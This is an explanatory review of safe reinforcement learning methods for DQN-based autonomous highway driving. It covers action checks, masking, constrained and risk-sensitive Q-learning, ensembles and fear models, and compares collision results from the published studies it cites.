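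With the check, the agent converged after nearly 2,000 episodes and eventually lost only about 0.025 points per decision, where 0 was the best possible score. Without it, Double DQN never learned a decent policy and always ended in a collision. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from preventing crashes, because the check also filled the collision buffer with examples of what not to do. Testing an agent with the check but no record of its vetoes would have separated the two effects.

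Even the successful agent kept proposing unsafe actions. After training, Nageshrao and colleagues switched off random exploration and ran the agent for another 30,000 episodes. The number of vetoes stayed level when the network was frozen, and fell but never reached zero when it kept learning from new vetoes. They suggest this was because the network's values are approximate and the rules are rigid. The reward may also have contributed. In their example settings, it penalised a short gap only below 40 metres, whereas the safety check required 45 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s. For gaps between 40 and 45 metres, the stored vetoes were the agent's only way to learn to keep back.

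The rule could have let the ego vehicle crash even after vetoing the network's choice. Suppose the vehicle is 51 metres behind a slower car, closing at 10 m/s, and the network keeps choosing to hold its speed. One second later the gap is 41 metres and the rule takes over, but it also holds the speed because the time to collision is still above three seconds. It does the same at 31 metres, brakes gently at 21, and brakes hard at 11 and again at 3. The simulator moves each car every second by its speed at the start of that second, so the two cars then overlap. With exact physics, the ego vehicle would have had 4 metres to spare. This is an easy case for the rule, because the car in front never brakes.

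In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) tested trained policies 3,000 times on a similar three-lane road. The policy whose only safeguard was the same kind of rule still collided, and did so more often in heavier traffic. They argue that fixed rules cannot cope with everything other drivers might do, and may also restrict the car unnecessarily.

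To address this, Baheri and colleagues added a recurrent neural network, which carries information over from earlier steps, to predict the traffic several steps ahead. If any predicted state broke the distance rule, the agent received a large penalty. The car still carried out the action, so the predictor changed the reward but did not veto anything. The policy with both the distance rule and the predictor had significantly fewer collisions, though not zero. The predictor was trained on recordings of an agent that could already drive. Those recordings probably included few of the situations that a beginner gets into, which is when a safe-exploration method most needs the predictions.

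### Why one baseline always crashed and another seldom did

In a second study from 2019, the unprotected agent did far better. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also trained Double DQN with and without a check, but on 400 metres of two-lane road in CARLA with two other cars. Their check predicted whether each of the other drivers was about to change lanes, using a model from regret theory, in which people choose partly by imagining how much they would regret each outcome. It then projected all the cars' positions 0.7 seconds ahead and vetoed any action that would bring them too close. It replaced a vetoed lane change with staying in lane, and a vetoed acceleration with slowing down.

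Over 1,500 training episodes, the protected agent never collided, while the unprotected one collided 129 times, or in 8.6% of episodes. Elsewhere the paper gives the unprotected agent's collision rate as 14.5%, and as 3.46% after the policy had converged. The protected agent earned much more reward over the first 200 episodes. By about episode 800, the unprotected agent had nearly caught up, although it remained less stable and always scored lower in the periodic evaluations.

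So the check was indispensable at Ford and merely helpful in CARLA. Several differences between the two set-ups could explain this.

Chen and colleagues' agent encountered the same two cars in the same starting positions every time. The Ford agent encountered up to 30 cars in random positions, and its target speed was more than twice as high.

In CARLA, the agent chose a new action roughly every 0.2 seconds. A single random action could change its speed by at most 0.4 m/s or move it sideways by 36 centimetres, and the next action could undo it. At Ford, a random action lasted one second and could change the speed by 4 m/s.

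Chen and colleagues lowered the exploration rate ε to 0.05, and Nageshrao and colleagues only to 0.2. Assume again that a random action causes a crash 8% of the time and the greedy action never does. Over 200 decisions, an agent would then finish 45% of its episodes without a crash at ε = 0.05, but only 4% at ε = 0.2. Nageshrao and colleagues' agent would seldom have reached the later part of an episode in training, however good its Q-values were.

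Every term in the Ford reward was zero or negative, which can make an early crash the agent's best choice. Nageshrao and colleagues don't state the collision reward, so it is unclear whether their agent faced this incentive. Chen and colleagues' agent didn't, because the penalty for a collision was 2,000 points, while the penalty for the worst possible driving was 18 points per step, which adds up to at most 1,800 after discounting with γ = 0.99.

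Neither study varied these factors one at a time. Most of the plain DQNs in the published measurements learned to complete at least some drives, so the Ford baseline probably did poorly more because the task was hard and the set-up unfavourable than because Double DQN generally can't learn without a check.

### What the network learns from a veto

A network may not learn which actions are dangerous if a check silently corrects every mistake. Zoon's master's thesis at Delft, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), tested this directly with Double DQN in CARLA. The agent drove a car along a single lane with about ten other cars. It couldn't steer, and every 1.5 seconds it chose one of 11 settings from full brake to full throttle. Zoon trained five agents per method for 1,000 episodes each.

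Zoon built two checks. One went through the actions in order of Q-value, or in random order when the agent was exploring, and took the first that passed. An action passed if the ego vehicle could still halt 10 metres short of the car ahead, assuming that car stopped dead.

The other check used a cautious fallback driver, a version of the intelligent driver model, and limited how far the network could depart from its choice according to the gap. With Zoon's settings and a speed of 10 m/s, the network had to act at least as cautiously as the fallback driver when the gap was below about 16 metres, and could choose any action above about 42 metres. In between, the permitted departure grew in proportion to the gap. This version may be easier to build because it needs only one safe action for each situation, rather than a judgement on whether every action is safe.

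Agents trained with either check had no collisions in training. The unprotected agents crashed in training and still had 0.2 collisions per kilometre when Zoon tested them afterwards. The protected agents drove about as fast as the unprotected ones.

Zoon then compared two ways of learning from vetoes, using the ranking check. The first stores a *fabricated experience*, which records the vetoed action as if it had caused a collision, much as Nageshrao and colleagues did. The second leaves the buffer alone and adds a term to the error that training reduces:

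$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} O_i\,\frac{e^{\beta \hat{y}_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\beta \hat{y}_j}}$$

Here *ŷᵢ* is the network's Q-value for action *i*, *yᵢ* is its target, *n* is the number of actions, and *Oᵢ* is 1 if the check would veto the action and 0 otherwise. The fraction is close to 1 for an action whose Q-value is far above the rest and close to 0 for one whose Q-value is far below them. The new term penalises the network for ranking forbidden actions highly. λ sets the weight of this penalty, and β sets how strongly the fraction favours the highest Q-values. This method needs no invented rewards, but it requires running the check on every action in a state, including those the agent didn't propose.

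| How the network learned from vetoes | Check during the test | Collisions per km | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated experiences | Off | 0.0 | 6.0 m/s |
| Extra error term | Off | 0.0 | 7.0 m/s |
| Not at all | Off | 1.1 | 5.2 m/s |
| Not at all | On | 0.0 | 6.5 m/s |

At the end of training, the agents that learned nothing from their vetoes still proposed an unsafe action about one time in three. Their crash rates without the check varied widely between agents, since nothing had shaped their Q-values for dangerous actions. The agents trained with the extra error term drove fastest, but one of their five training runs broke down numerically and Zoon had to replace it.

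Krasowski and colleagues found the same weakness on a harder task, with PPO instead of a DQN. Their agent had to reach a target position among cars replayed from recordings of German motorways. They trained two types of network with masking and two without. The agents trained without a mask collided in 0.8% and 1.3% of test drives. Those trained with one caused no collisions while it was in place, but collided in 27% and 23% of drives when the researchers removed it. Masking had kept these agents out of dangerous situations, so they had never learned to handle them.

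By contrast, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, removed their checks for testing and found no such collapse. They trained a DDPG agent, not a DQN, to follow another car. Their "safety cages" overrode unsafe commands in training and also gave the agent an extra learning signal. In ordinary test traffic, a small network had 120 collisions when trained without the cages and none when trained with them. A larger network had none either way, so the evidence for a benefit in ordinary traffic comes from the small network, which was otherwise too weak for the task.

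These results are consistent with the learning signal mattering more than the veto. Agents that received a penalty or other signal for vetoed actions drove safely without the check, and the others didn't. But both successes involved following a car in a single lane, where keeping a safe distance is nearly always enough. None of these studies showed that an agent can learn from a check for lane changes well enough to do without it.

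Training with a check isn't always necessary for safe driving afterwards. Krasowski and colleagues tested agents with a mask that they had trained without one. These agents caused no collisions and reached the target in 87% of drives, as often as the better of the two agents trained with the mask. But in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield outperformed agents given one only afterwards, on tasks that included cruise control. The suggested reason is that an agent trained without a shield may have learned an unsafe strategy, which the shield then keeps interrupting. A developer who trains only in simulation could accept that risk to save computing time, but the check has to be there from the start if crashes during training are themselves a problem.

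### Where the guarantee ends

A check performs best when the test matches its assumptions. Shi and colleagues designed theirs for a car ahead that brakes suddenly, and their agent never crashed in SUMO tests with emergency braking. A PPO agent that relied only on penalties for collisions and near misses crashed in 21% of those tests, and in 3% under normal conditions. However, a conventional driver model with similar distance rules and no learning also never crashed, and it drove at about the same speed. In that experiment, the rule prevented the crashes, while learning mainly made the ride smoother.

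Chen and colleagues' zero depends on an even closer match, because the other cars in their simulation followed the same regret model that the check used to predict them. The researchers fitted that model to one person in a driving simulator and assumed that all drivers were alike. The model reproduced 83% of that person's lane-change decisions. If it did equally well on real drivers, it would misjudge about one decision in six.

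Krasowski and colleagues' check computed every position that each car could reach within the limits of physics and traffic law, rather than guessing what its driver intended. It approved a manoeuvre only if the ego vehicle's path stayed clear of all those positions. This caution reduced how often the agents reached the target, to 75% and 88% of test drives, compared with 95% and 97% for agents without the mask. They had particular trouble in dense traffic, where the other cars' possible positions left little free road. Assuming tighter limits on the other cars would free up space, but a driver who exceeded them could then cause a crash. The count of zero collisions excludes those that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as a replayed car running into it from behind.

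The proof by induction also requires that a safe action always exists. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s on a clear road, and a car at 20 m/s cuts in 20 metres ahead. The 72-metre rule rejects every action, because even full braking can't restore the gap in time if the other car also brakes. The ego vehicle isn't at fault, since the rule's model left out the other driver's move. Krasowski and colleagues switch to a separately verified cruise control in such cases, and most of the other checks brake. Zoon avoided the problem at the start of each episode by placing the car where it had room to stop.

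The check also needs accurate information about its own car. Zoon's required the exact acceleration for each pedal position, which came from measurements of one simulated Tesla, and it received perfect information about the traffic. If a car keeps a 72-metre gap assuming it can brake at 6 m/s², but a wet road limits it to 5 m/s², it will need 15 metres more than it has.

One response is to let the rule change with conditions, which would also address the rigidity that Nageshrao and colleagues blamed for some of their vetoes. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) concerns shields whose safety requirement contains adjustable quantities. In a car, one such quantity could be the braking rate, which the system would lower in rain. Raeesi, Khosravi and Sarhadi (2025) built a shield for automated vehicles from zonotopes, many-sided shapes that can enclose every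 position a car might reach and need little computation. Zonotopes could therefore reduce the computing burden that Krasowski and colleagues ran into, but they enclose every possible position only if the limits assumed for how other drivers brake and steer are correct.

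## Can a DQN learn to avoid risk by itself?

A network can learn from experience which actions are dangerous, whereas an action check relies on its designer's assumptions. Most methods that learn this way change what the agent optimises and do little to make its exploration safer.

### A limit on cost

A *constrained* problem counts crashes as a cost, separate from the reward. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while its expected cost stays at or below a limit *d*:

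$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the agent's policy and *cₜ* is the cost at time *t*. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost is the probability of a crash, so a limit of 0.001 allows one crash in 1,000 drives. With a collision penalty, the designer would have to work out which crash rate is worthwhile for the agent given that penalty.

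An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, and the second earns 70 at a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks the first policy higher, but only the second meets the limit.

The usual way to solve such a problem is with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ (lambda), a penalty weight that changes during training. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost. At intervals, the algorithm compares the recent average cost *C* with the limit and adjusts the weight:

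$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(C - d)\big)$$

The weight λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The learning rate α sets how fast it changes. In the textbook's example, the two policies are equally good when λ is 20/7, or about 2.86. If λ starts at 0 and α is 0.1, each update adds 0.4, so the agent exceeds the limit for eight updates before it switches to the lower-cost policy. Each update then subtracts 0.3, and after two of them the agent switches back. It keeps alternating, so it meets the limit only on average.

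A limit of zero causes a different problem. The cost can't fall below zero, so λ can never decrease. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit of zero on collisions between agents, so it caps λ.

### Why a changing penalty spoils old experience

A changing weight λ suits algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but a DQN also learns from old records. Suppose the agent crashes when λ is 10 and stores a reward of −10. Once λ has risen to 50, the same crash should count as −50, and the replay buffer contains a mixture of the two. The agent can avoid this by storing reward and cost separately and combining them when it draws a record, but its Q-values still reflect the old weight. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* that after a large change in λ, the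 network has to relearn all its Q-values, which is slow.

SafeDQN, the method that Schmidt and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses two networks to get round this. One learns the value of each action in reward, as in an ordinary DQN. The other learns its expected cost, with the target

$$y_C = c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q_C(s',a')$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest combined value:

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_C(s,a)$$

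λ enters only at this last step, so changing it takes effect at once, without retraining either network. The paper prints a plus sign in this formula, but with a cost of +1 for a crash, that would make the agent seek out danger. The minus sign matches the paper's penalised reward, *r* − λ*c*. A plus sign is correct only if the cost is a negative reward, as in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

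The reward network's target is calculated as if the agent will go on to maximise reward, and the cost network's target as if it will drive as safely as possible. Suppose a lane change leads to a gap where driving on fast earns 10 on average but often ends in a crash, while braking earns 2 and never causes one. The networks would value the lane change at about 10 in reward and 0 in cost, although no single way of driving achieves both. Schmidt and colleagues also tried a version in which both targets use the action with the best combined value. This raised the average return at a roundabout from 44 to 97, but it also raised the crash rate on a highway from 18% to 38%.

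### What SafeDQN achieved

Schmidt and colleagues compared SafeDQN with a DQN in six SUMO scenarios, training each method four times per scenario for 2 million decisions per run. To make the traffic less predictable, they had a random car ahead of the ego vehicle brake hard every three seconds. Both agents earned up to 1 point per step for speed and 100 for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for a crash or a wrong turn. SafeDQN also received a cost of 1 for each crash, with a limit of 0.001.

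| Scenario | DQN crash rate | SafeDQN crash rate | DQN return | SafeDQN return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0% | 0% | 78 | 150 |
| Right turn | 30% | 0% | 74 | 156 |
| Roundabout | 4% | 0% | 42 | 44 |
| Highway driving | 20% | 18% | 14 | 107 |
| Highway merge | 0% | 0% | 4 | 5 |
| Highway split | 0% | 0% | 40 | 132 |

The crash rates in the table come from roughly the safest tenth of each run's tests, not from the final networks. The researchers tested each agent repeatedly during training, on 100 drives at a time. For each run, they discarded every test whose crash rate was above the run's 10th percentile, then reported the remaining test with the highest return. The stated interval between tests is 50 million decisions, which is longer than the training. If it was 50,000, each run had 40 tests. A policy that crashes in 3% of drives has about a 5% chance of completing 100 without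 a crash, so about two in 40 tests of such a policy would show a crash rate of zero.

The same rule applied to both methods, so it doesn't explain why SafeDQN did better on the right turn. But the DQN's 30% crash rate there varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points, and in three scenarios its selected policies had no crashes either. A policy can also avoid crashes and still drive poorly. In the merging scenario, SafeDQN's average return was only 5, and arrival alone earns 100, so at most about half of its drives can have reached the goal.

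SafeDQN also penalized crashes more heavily. Its λ started at 100, so an action that caused an immediate crash lost about 200 points in the combined value, compared with 100 for the DQN. The algorithm updated λ every 2,000 decisions, or 1,000 times in all, with a learning rate of 1. Driving without any crashes would have lowered λ by 0.001 per update, or 1 over all of training. A constant crash rate of 10% would have raised it to about 199. The learned weight therefore depended heavily on its starting value. A DQN with a fixed penalty of 200 would have shown how much the second network and the adjustable weight contributed.

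The second network does let a developer inspect its estimates of risk separately. Across the six scenarios, it flagged as dangerous between 81% and 96% of the actions in the buffer that led straight to a crash. In five scenarios, at least 88% of the actions it flagged did lead straight to a crash, but in highway driving only 21% did. This measure counts a correct warning two steps before a crash as a false alarm, but so many false alarms may help explain why SafeDQN barely reduced crashes in highway driving.

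Girstl and colleagues argue that the two-network design is wasteful because both networks must learn how the surroundings respond to the agent's actions. Their alternative, SafeDSR, learns this once. One network predicts which features of the surroundings the agent will encounter after each action, counting later ones less. Two short lists of weights convert this prediction into expected reward and expected cost. If the designer changes what counts as unsafe, the agent mainly has to relearn the cost weights. In a grid world with cells to avoid, SafeDSR adapted to new costs within a few interactions and otherwise performed about as well as established methods. The grid contained no traffic, and Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that it is much simpler than the problems current methods address.

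### Removing costly actions altogether

In a weighted sum of reward and risk, as with a collision penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh some risk. Suppose driving fast is worth 10 with a crash probability of 5%, and driving slowly is worth 8 with a probability of 0.1%. With a risk weight of λ = 20, the combined values are 9.0 and 7.98, so the agent drives fast. With λ = 100, they are 5.0 and 7.9, so it drives slowly. A threshold of 1% on the crash probability would exclude driving fast regardless of its reward.

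Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, use thresholds of this kind. Their agent removes every action whose cost is too high, both when it acts and inside the training target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in S(s')} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Here *S*(*s′*) is the set of actions that remain in the next state. As with a mask, leaving forbidden actions in the target can mislead the agent. In a small example from Kalweit and colleagues, the best route is worth 3 but passes through an unsafe state. A safe turn just before that state leads to a reward of 1, and a separate safe route is worth 2. An agent that removes unsafe actions only when it acts heads for the 3, finds the way blocked and gets 1, while one that also removes them from the target takes the route worth 2.

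They tested the method on lane changes in SUMO. The network learned to predict the number of lane changes over the next five decisions, or ten seconds, with a limit of two. It first learned to predict the count one decision ahead, used that prediction to learn the count two decisions ahead, and so on up to five. With such a short horizon the counts need no discounting, so a designer can write the limit as "two in ten seconds". Schmidt and colleagues object that no fixed horizon is safe, because an action can lead to a crash long afterwards.

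In ten training runs, the constrained agent was the only one that kept to every limit while driving close to its desired speed. An agent that applied the limits only when it acted never changed lanes at all. However, the experiment didn't test whether a network can learn to avoid collisions. A hand-written check determined whether each lane change was safe, SUMO's own controller kept the distance to the car ahead, and the paper gives no crash rates.

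### Judging an action by its worst outcomes

The methods so far use average returns, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that overtaking a lorry returns 10 in 95% of cases and −100 in the other 5%, while staying behind always returns 4.

| Action | Average return | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 4.5 | −45 |
| Stay behind | 4 | 4 |

An ordinary DQN with accurate values would overtake. An agent that compared actions by their worst tenth of outcomes would stay behind, because half of the worst tenth for overtaking are crashes. This measure is called the *conditional value at risk*.

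A *quantile DQN* learns the figures that such an agent needs. Instead of one Q-value per action, it has, for example, 50 outputs per action, each standing for 2% of the possible returns, from worst to best. Training weights errors unevenly. For the output that a tenth of returns should fall below, an overestimate counts nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the output down to the right level. To compare actions by their worst tenth of returns, the agent averages the five lowest outputs for each action.

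An agent that learns the distribution of returns becomes careful only if it also uses that distribution to choose actions. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained agents in SUMO to drive a 12-metre lorry across a junction where buildings hid the crossing traffic. An agent earned 10 points for passing the junction and lost 10 for a collision. The crossing cars ignored the lorry, which made collisions more frequent. Each agent trained for 3 million decisions with each of five random seeds, and drove 1,000 test episodes per seed.

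| Agent | Collisions | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.7% | 15.9 s |
| Quantile version, choosing by the average | 10.8% | 15.8 s |
| Quantile version, choosing by the worst half | 0.1% | 24.0 s |

The two agents that chose by the average drove through at full speed when they saw no other car. The third slowed down until it could see round the corner. Both quantile agents had learned that a collision was possible, so the one that crashed took the risk because its objective made it worthwhile. A rough calculation with their discount factor of 0.95 per second confirms this. Crossing after 16 seconds is worth 4.4, which a 10.7% chance of a collision reduces to about 3.5. Crossing safely after 24 seconds is worth 2.9, so the faster plan has the better average. Over the worst half of outcomes, however, the faster plan is worth only about 2.5, less than the safe one.

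A larger collision penalty could also reverse the first ranking, but comparing worst outcomes avoids the training problems that large penalties can cause. This approach does require patience from other road users, because the car takes longer to cross. At a second junction with denser traffic, choosing by the worst tenth of outcomes instead of the average lowered collisions from 1.7% to 0.2% but raised the crossing time from 33 to 45 seconds.

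Hoel and colleagues argue that caution has to be part of the training rather than added afterwards. Suppose a car can stay behind a lorry, worth 0, or move to the middle lane. From there it can drive on safely, worth 1, or squeeze through a gap, worth 3 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. An agent trained to maximise the average outcome plans to take the gap, which averages 1.5, so its estimates for moving to the middle lane include the −3. If it then starts comparing worst outcomes, it stays behind the lorry because of that −3, even though it would now drive on safely from the middle lane.

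### A quantile DQN in changed traffic

Toadere (2025) tested both ideas in highway-env for a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation*. Toadere trained a DQN, a quantile DQN and two cautious versions of the quantile DQN for 50,000 decisions on a three-lane road with 50 other cars. One cautious version chose actions by the lowest 40% of its outputs, and the other by the lowest 10%. Toadere trained each agent with five seeds and tested it on 1,000 drives per seed, first on the same road and then with one feature of the traffic changed. The table shows how many drives ended in a collision.

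| Test traffic | DQN | Quantile DQN | Lowest 40% | Lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lanes, as in training | 20.4% | 15.4% | 8.7% | 5.7% |
| Four lanes | 20.8% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Six lanes | 20.8% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| Aggressive drivers | 24.5% | 25.0% | 20.1% | 13.0% |
| Traffic 1.5 times as dense | 81.4% | 86.8% | 83.9% | 84.6% |

On the training road, the gap between the DQN and the ordinary quantile DQN could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the DQN's rate alone is 5.9 points. The drop to 5.7% for the most cautious version is more convincing. But that caution did not help in dense traffic, where all four agents crashed in more than 80% of drives. Toadere suspects that they had not trained for long enough. Another likely reason is that the agents' estimates of the worst outcomes came from lighter traffic and were wrong for dense traffic.

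The thesis describes a change to how the cautious agents pick actions, but not to the training target. If the target still assumed that the agents chose actions by the average, they had the flaw that Hoel and colleagues describe, and building caution into the target might have given better results.

The rewards in the same tests varied much less than the collision rates. On the training road, the DQN averaged 30.4 points and the most cautious agent 31.4, but the DQN crashed more than three times as often. On four lanes, the ordinary quantile DQN earned slightly more than the version that used the lowest 40%, but crashed nearly twice as often. Toadere concludes that highway-env's default reward does too little to discourage collisions, which agrees with the high break-even risks implied by that reward.

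### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

A distribution of returns describes uncertainty due to chance, such as whether a car will appear from behind a building, which more data doesn't remove. An agent can also be uncertain because it has never seen anything like the present situation, but a single network's output doesn't show this. If the network was trained only on ordinary traffic, it will still output a Q-value for a stationary car on the motorway.

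An *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same task, can show where an agent lacks experience, because the networks' estimates differ more there. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ten networks, each on a random half of the agent's experience. They added a second network with fixed random weights to each one. Training can compensate for the second network's random output only where there are data, so the ten estimates are similar in familiar traffic and diverge elsewhere.

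The agent measures disagreement as the standard deviation of an action's ten Q-values divided by their average. If the Q-values average 50 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the disagreement is 0.01. The researchers found values of about 0.01 in ordinary traffic after training, and set a threshold of 0.02. The agent takes the action with the highest average Q-value among the actions whose disagreement is below the threshold. If there are none, it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

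They trained the ensemble and a Double DQN to drive a 16-metre lorry on a three-lane motorway in SUMO, where the other cars' desired speeds ranged from 15 to 35 m/s. Both soon completed all 100 test drives without a collision, although the Double DQN occasionally crashed later in training. The researchers then placed a stationary car 300 metres ahead of the lorry, with slow traffic in the next lane. The Double DQN braked too late and hit it. The ensemble's disagreement exceeded the threshold as soon as the car came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the lorry, which needed about 78 metres to stop from 25 m/s, braked in time. In another test, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the next lane. The Double DQN pulled out in front of it, while the ensemble waited for it to pass.

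These two cases are demonstrations and don't give crash rates, but Hoel and colleagues tested the same idea more systematically in their 2021 junction study. An ensemble without a threshold crashed more often as they raised the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 to 25 m/s. A strict threshold kept collisions close to zero, but more drives ran out of time because the lorry waited. The method also assumes that stopping is safe, which is often true before a junction but less often in the middle of one. Training the ensemble took 72 hours in the motorway study, compared with 36 for the Double DQN.

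### Why a DQN that stops crashing may start again

An agent can also lose its experience of danger. Once it drives safely, new records gradually overwrite the crashes in its replay buffer. In highway-env's example, the last crash would be overwritten after about four hours of simulated driving without a new one. Nothing then keeps the Q-values of dangerous actions low, and updates on other situations can raise them until the agent tries those actions again.

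*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with a simple game. A player on a hill moves left or right, earns more the higher it stands, and dies if it goes over the edge at the top. A DQN quickly learned to stay clear of the edge. With further training, it learned to move right in every position, so it kept going over the edge. A large penalty for dying doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty is lost when the record of the death leaves the buffer. Keeping every record helps only partly, because deaths become an ever smaller share of the data.

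Random exploration normally hides the problem in traffic because it keeps causing new crashes. At the invented rates used earlier, an ε of 0.05 adds about one crash every 250 decisions, or about 60 in a buffer of 15,000. An agent that keeps learning after its developer makes exploration safer would lose these examples of crashes.

The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose is a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability *F*(*s*) that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each crash, the agent stores the states that preceded it in a separate danger buffer and never deletes them, which is practical as long as crashes are rare. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. Its estimate then lowers the DQN's target:

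$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - w\,F(s')$$

The weight *w* is phased in gradually and then stays fixed. In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 episodes. In the Atari game Asteroids, agents with a fear model died less often than a DQN, but in Seaquest they died about as often and scored more. Replaying deaths more often, without a fear model, did not help in the simple games. The Ford researchers had more success with their collision buffer, which held many more examples because it also stored vetoed actions.

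In a pole-balancing task, some agents kept failing when the fear model covered only the last five steps before a failure, because by then it was too late to recover. Agents did far better when it covered 20 steps. A car braking from 30 m/s at 6 m/s² takes five seconds to stop, so at one decision per second, a fear model for driving would have to cover more than five steps to include states where the car can still stop in time.

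None of these tests involved learning to drive in realistic traffic, and one of the method's assumptions fits traffic badly. Lipton and colleagues prove that the fear term reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters dangerous states. On a busy motorway, even a good driver spends much of the journey a few seconds from a possible collision, so the guarantee is weak. Work on the idea continues in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), where the agent estimates its fear by recalling similar past interactions.

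### The first crashes

Most of these methods need crashes before they can learn to avoid them. A Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. SafeDQN's multiplier starts at 100, but it multiplies a cost estimate that is arbitrary until the cost network has trained on collisions. On the right turn, Schmidt and colleagues found that most of the network's early warnings were wrong while crashes were frequent, and that it became reliable only after about a million decisions, halfway through training. A quantile DQN needs bad outcomes in its experience before its lowest outputs can represent them. If an action leads to a crash once in 20 attempts, the agent needs 14 attempts for an even chance of experiencing one. A fear model's danger buffer is empty until the first catastrophe.

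Faster learning can still reduce the total number of training collisions. In Toadere's training runs, the quantile agents' rewards levelled off after about 5,000 decisions, compared with 10,000 for the DQN. Much of the rise in reward came from longer episodes, so the quantile agents probably crashed less during that period, though the thesis gives no count of training collisions.

An ensemble could in principle avoid a crash it has never experienced, because its networks' estimates differ in any new situation. But Hoel and colleagues applied their threshold for this difference only after training. At the start of training, the estimates differ in every situation, so a strict threshold would make the lorry brake at every decision, and the agent would learn nothing about driving.

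One recent design uses learned risk to adjust a safety filter. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines worst-outcome estimates with an ensemble of networks for junctions without traffic lights. Its agent has continuous actions, so it isn't a DQN. A filter based on equations of motion corrects the agent's actions, more strictly when the networks are more uncertain. Li and colleagues report that this balanced safety and speed better than other safe-learning methods, including in unfamiliar situations. However, until the training data includes a crash, only the filter contains any information about what would cause one.

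## Does it help to replace random actions with expert advice?

An adviser can provide information about danger before the agent first crashes. One way to use an adviser is to keep epsilon-greedy exploration but replace the random actions with actions the adviser chooses. DQN can learn from these actions because it is off-policy.

The invented rates used earlier illustrate the possible benefit. One decision in five came at a hazardous moment, when a random action caused a crash 40% of the time. Suppose the adviser's choice causes a crash in only 5% of those moments.

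| Stage of training | Crash chance per decision, random exploration | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 8% | 1% |
| ε = 0.5, network still untrained | 8% | 4.5% |
| ε = 0.05, greedy action fatal in 10% of hazardous moments | 2.3% | 1.95% |

The adviser can prevent crashes only when it chooses the action. If the adviser is good, lowering ε too early makes the agent more dangerous, because the network takes over decisions before it has learned to drive. Late in training, the adviser makes so few decisions that it hardly affects the crash rate.

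The advice can come from recorded demonstrations, from a human or rule-based driver, or from a language model.

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

Demonstrations let a network learn before it makes its first decision. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 42 Atari games. A person played each game between three and twelve times, which produced 5,574 to 75,472 records per game. The agent trained on these records alone for 750,000 updates before it began to play. Its own new records eventually overwrote its older ones in the replay buffer, but the demonstrations stayed there permanently.

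Good demonstrations leave gaps in the data. A driver who always brakes behind a lorry leaves no record of accelerating there, so the network's value for accelerating remains arbitrary. If that value happens to be high, the maximum in the DQN target selects it and spreads the error to earlier states. Hester and colleagues therefore added a term to the training error:

$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

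Here *a_E* is the demonstrator's action, and the margin ℓ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for all others. If the network assigns a value of 5 to accelerating and 3 to braking, and the demonstrator braked, the term is 5.8 − 3 = 2.8. It reaches zero once the value of braking is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action.

Over the first million steps, this agent outscored a strong DQN variant without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. The variant needed an average of 83 million steps to catch up. Simply starting with a buffer full of demonstrations worked less well in the two games where the researchers tested it.

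These are game scores, so they are only indirect evidence that demonstrations would make for a safer start in traffic. The margin also trains the network to prefer the demonstrator's action without any data on what the other actions lead to. If the agent drifts into a situation that the demonstrator always avoided, the demonstrations may be of little use.

### A driver who takes over

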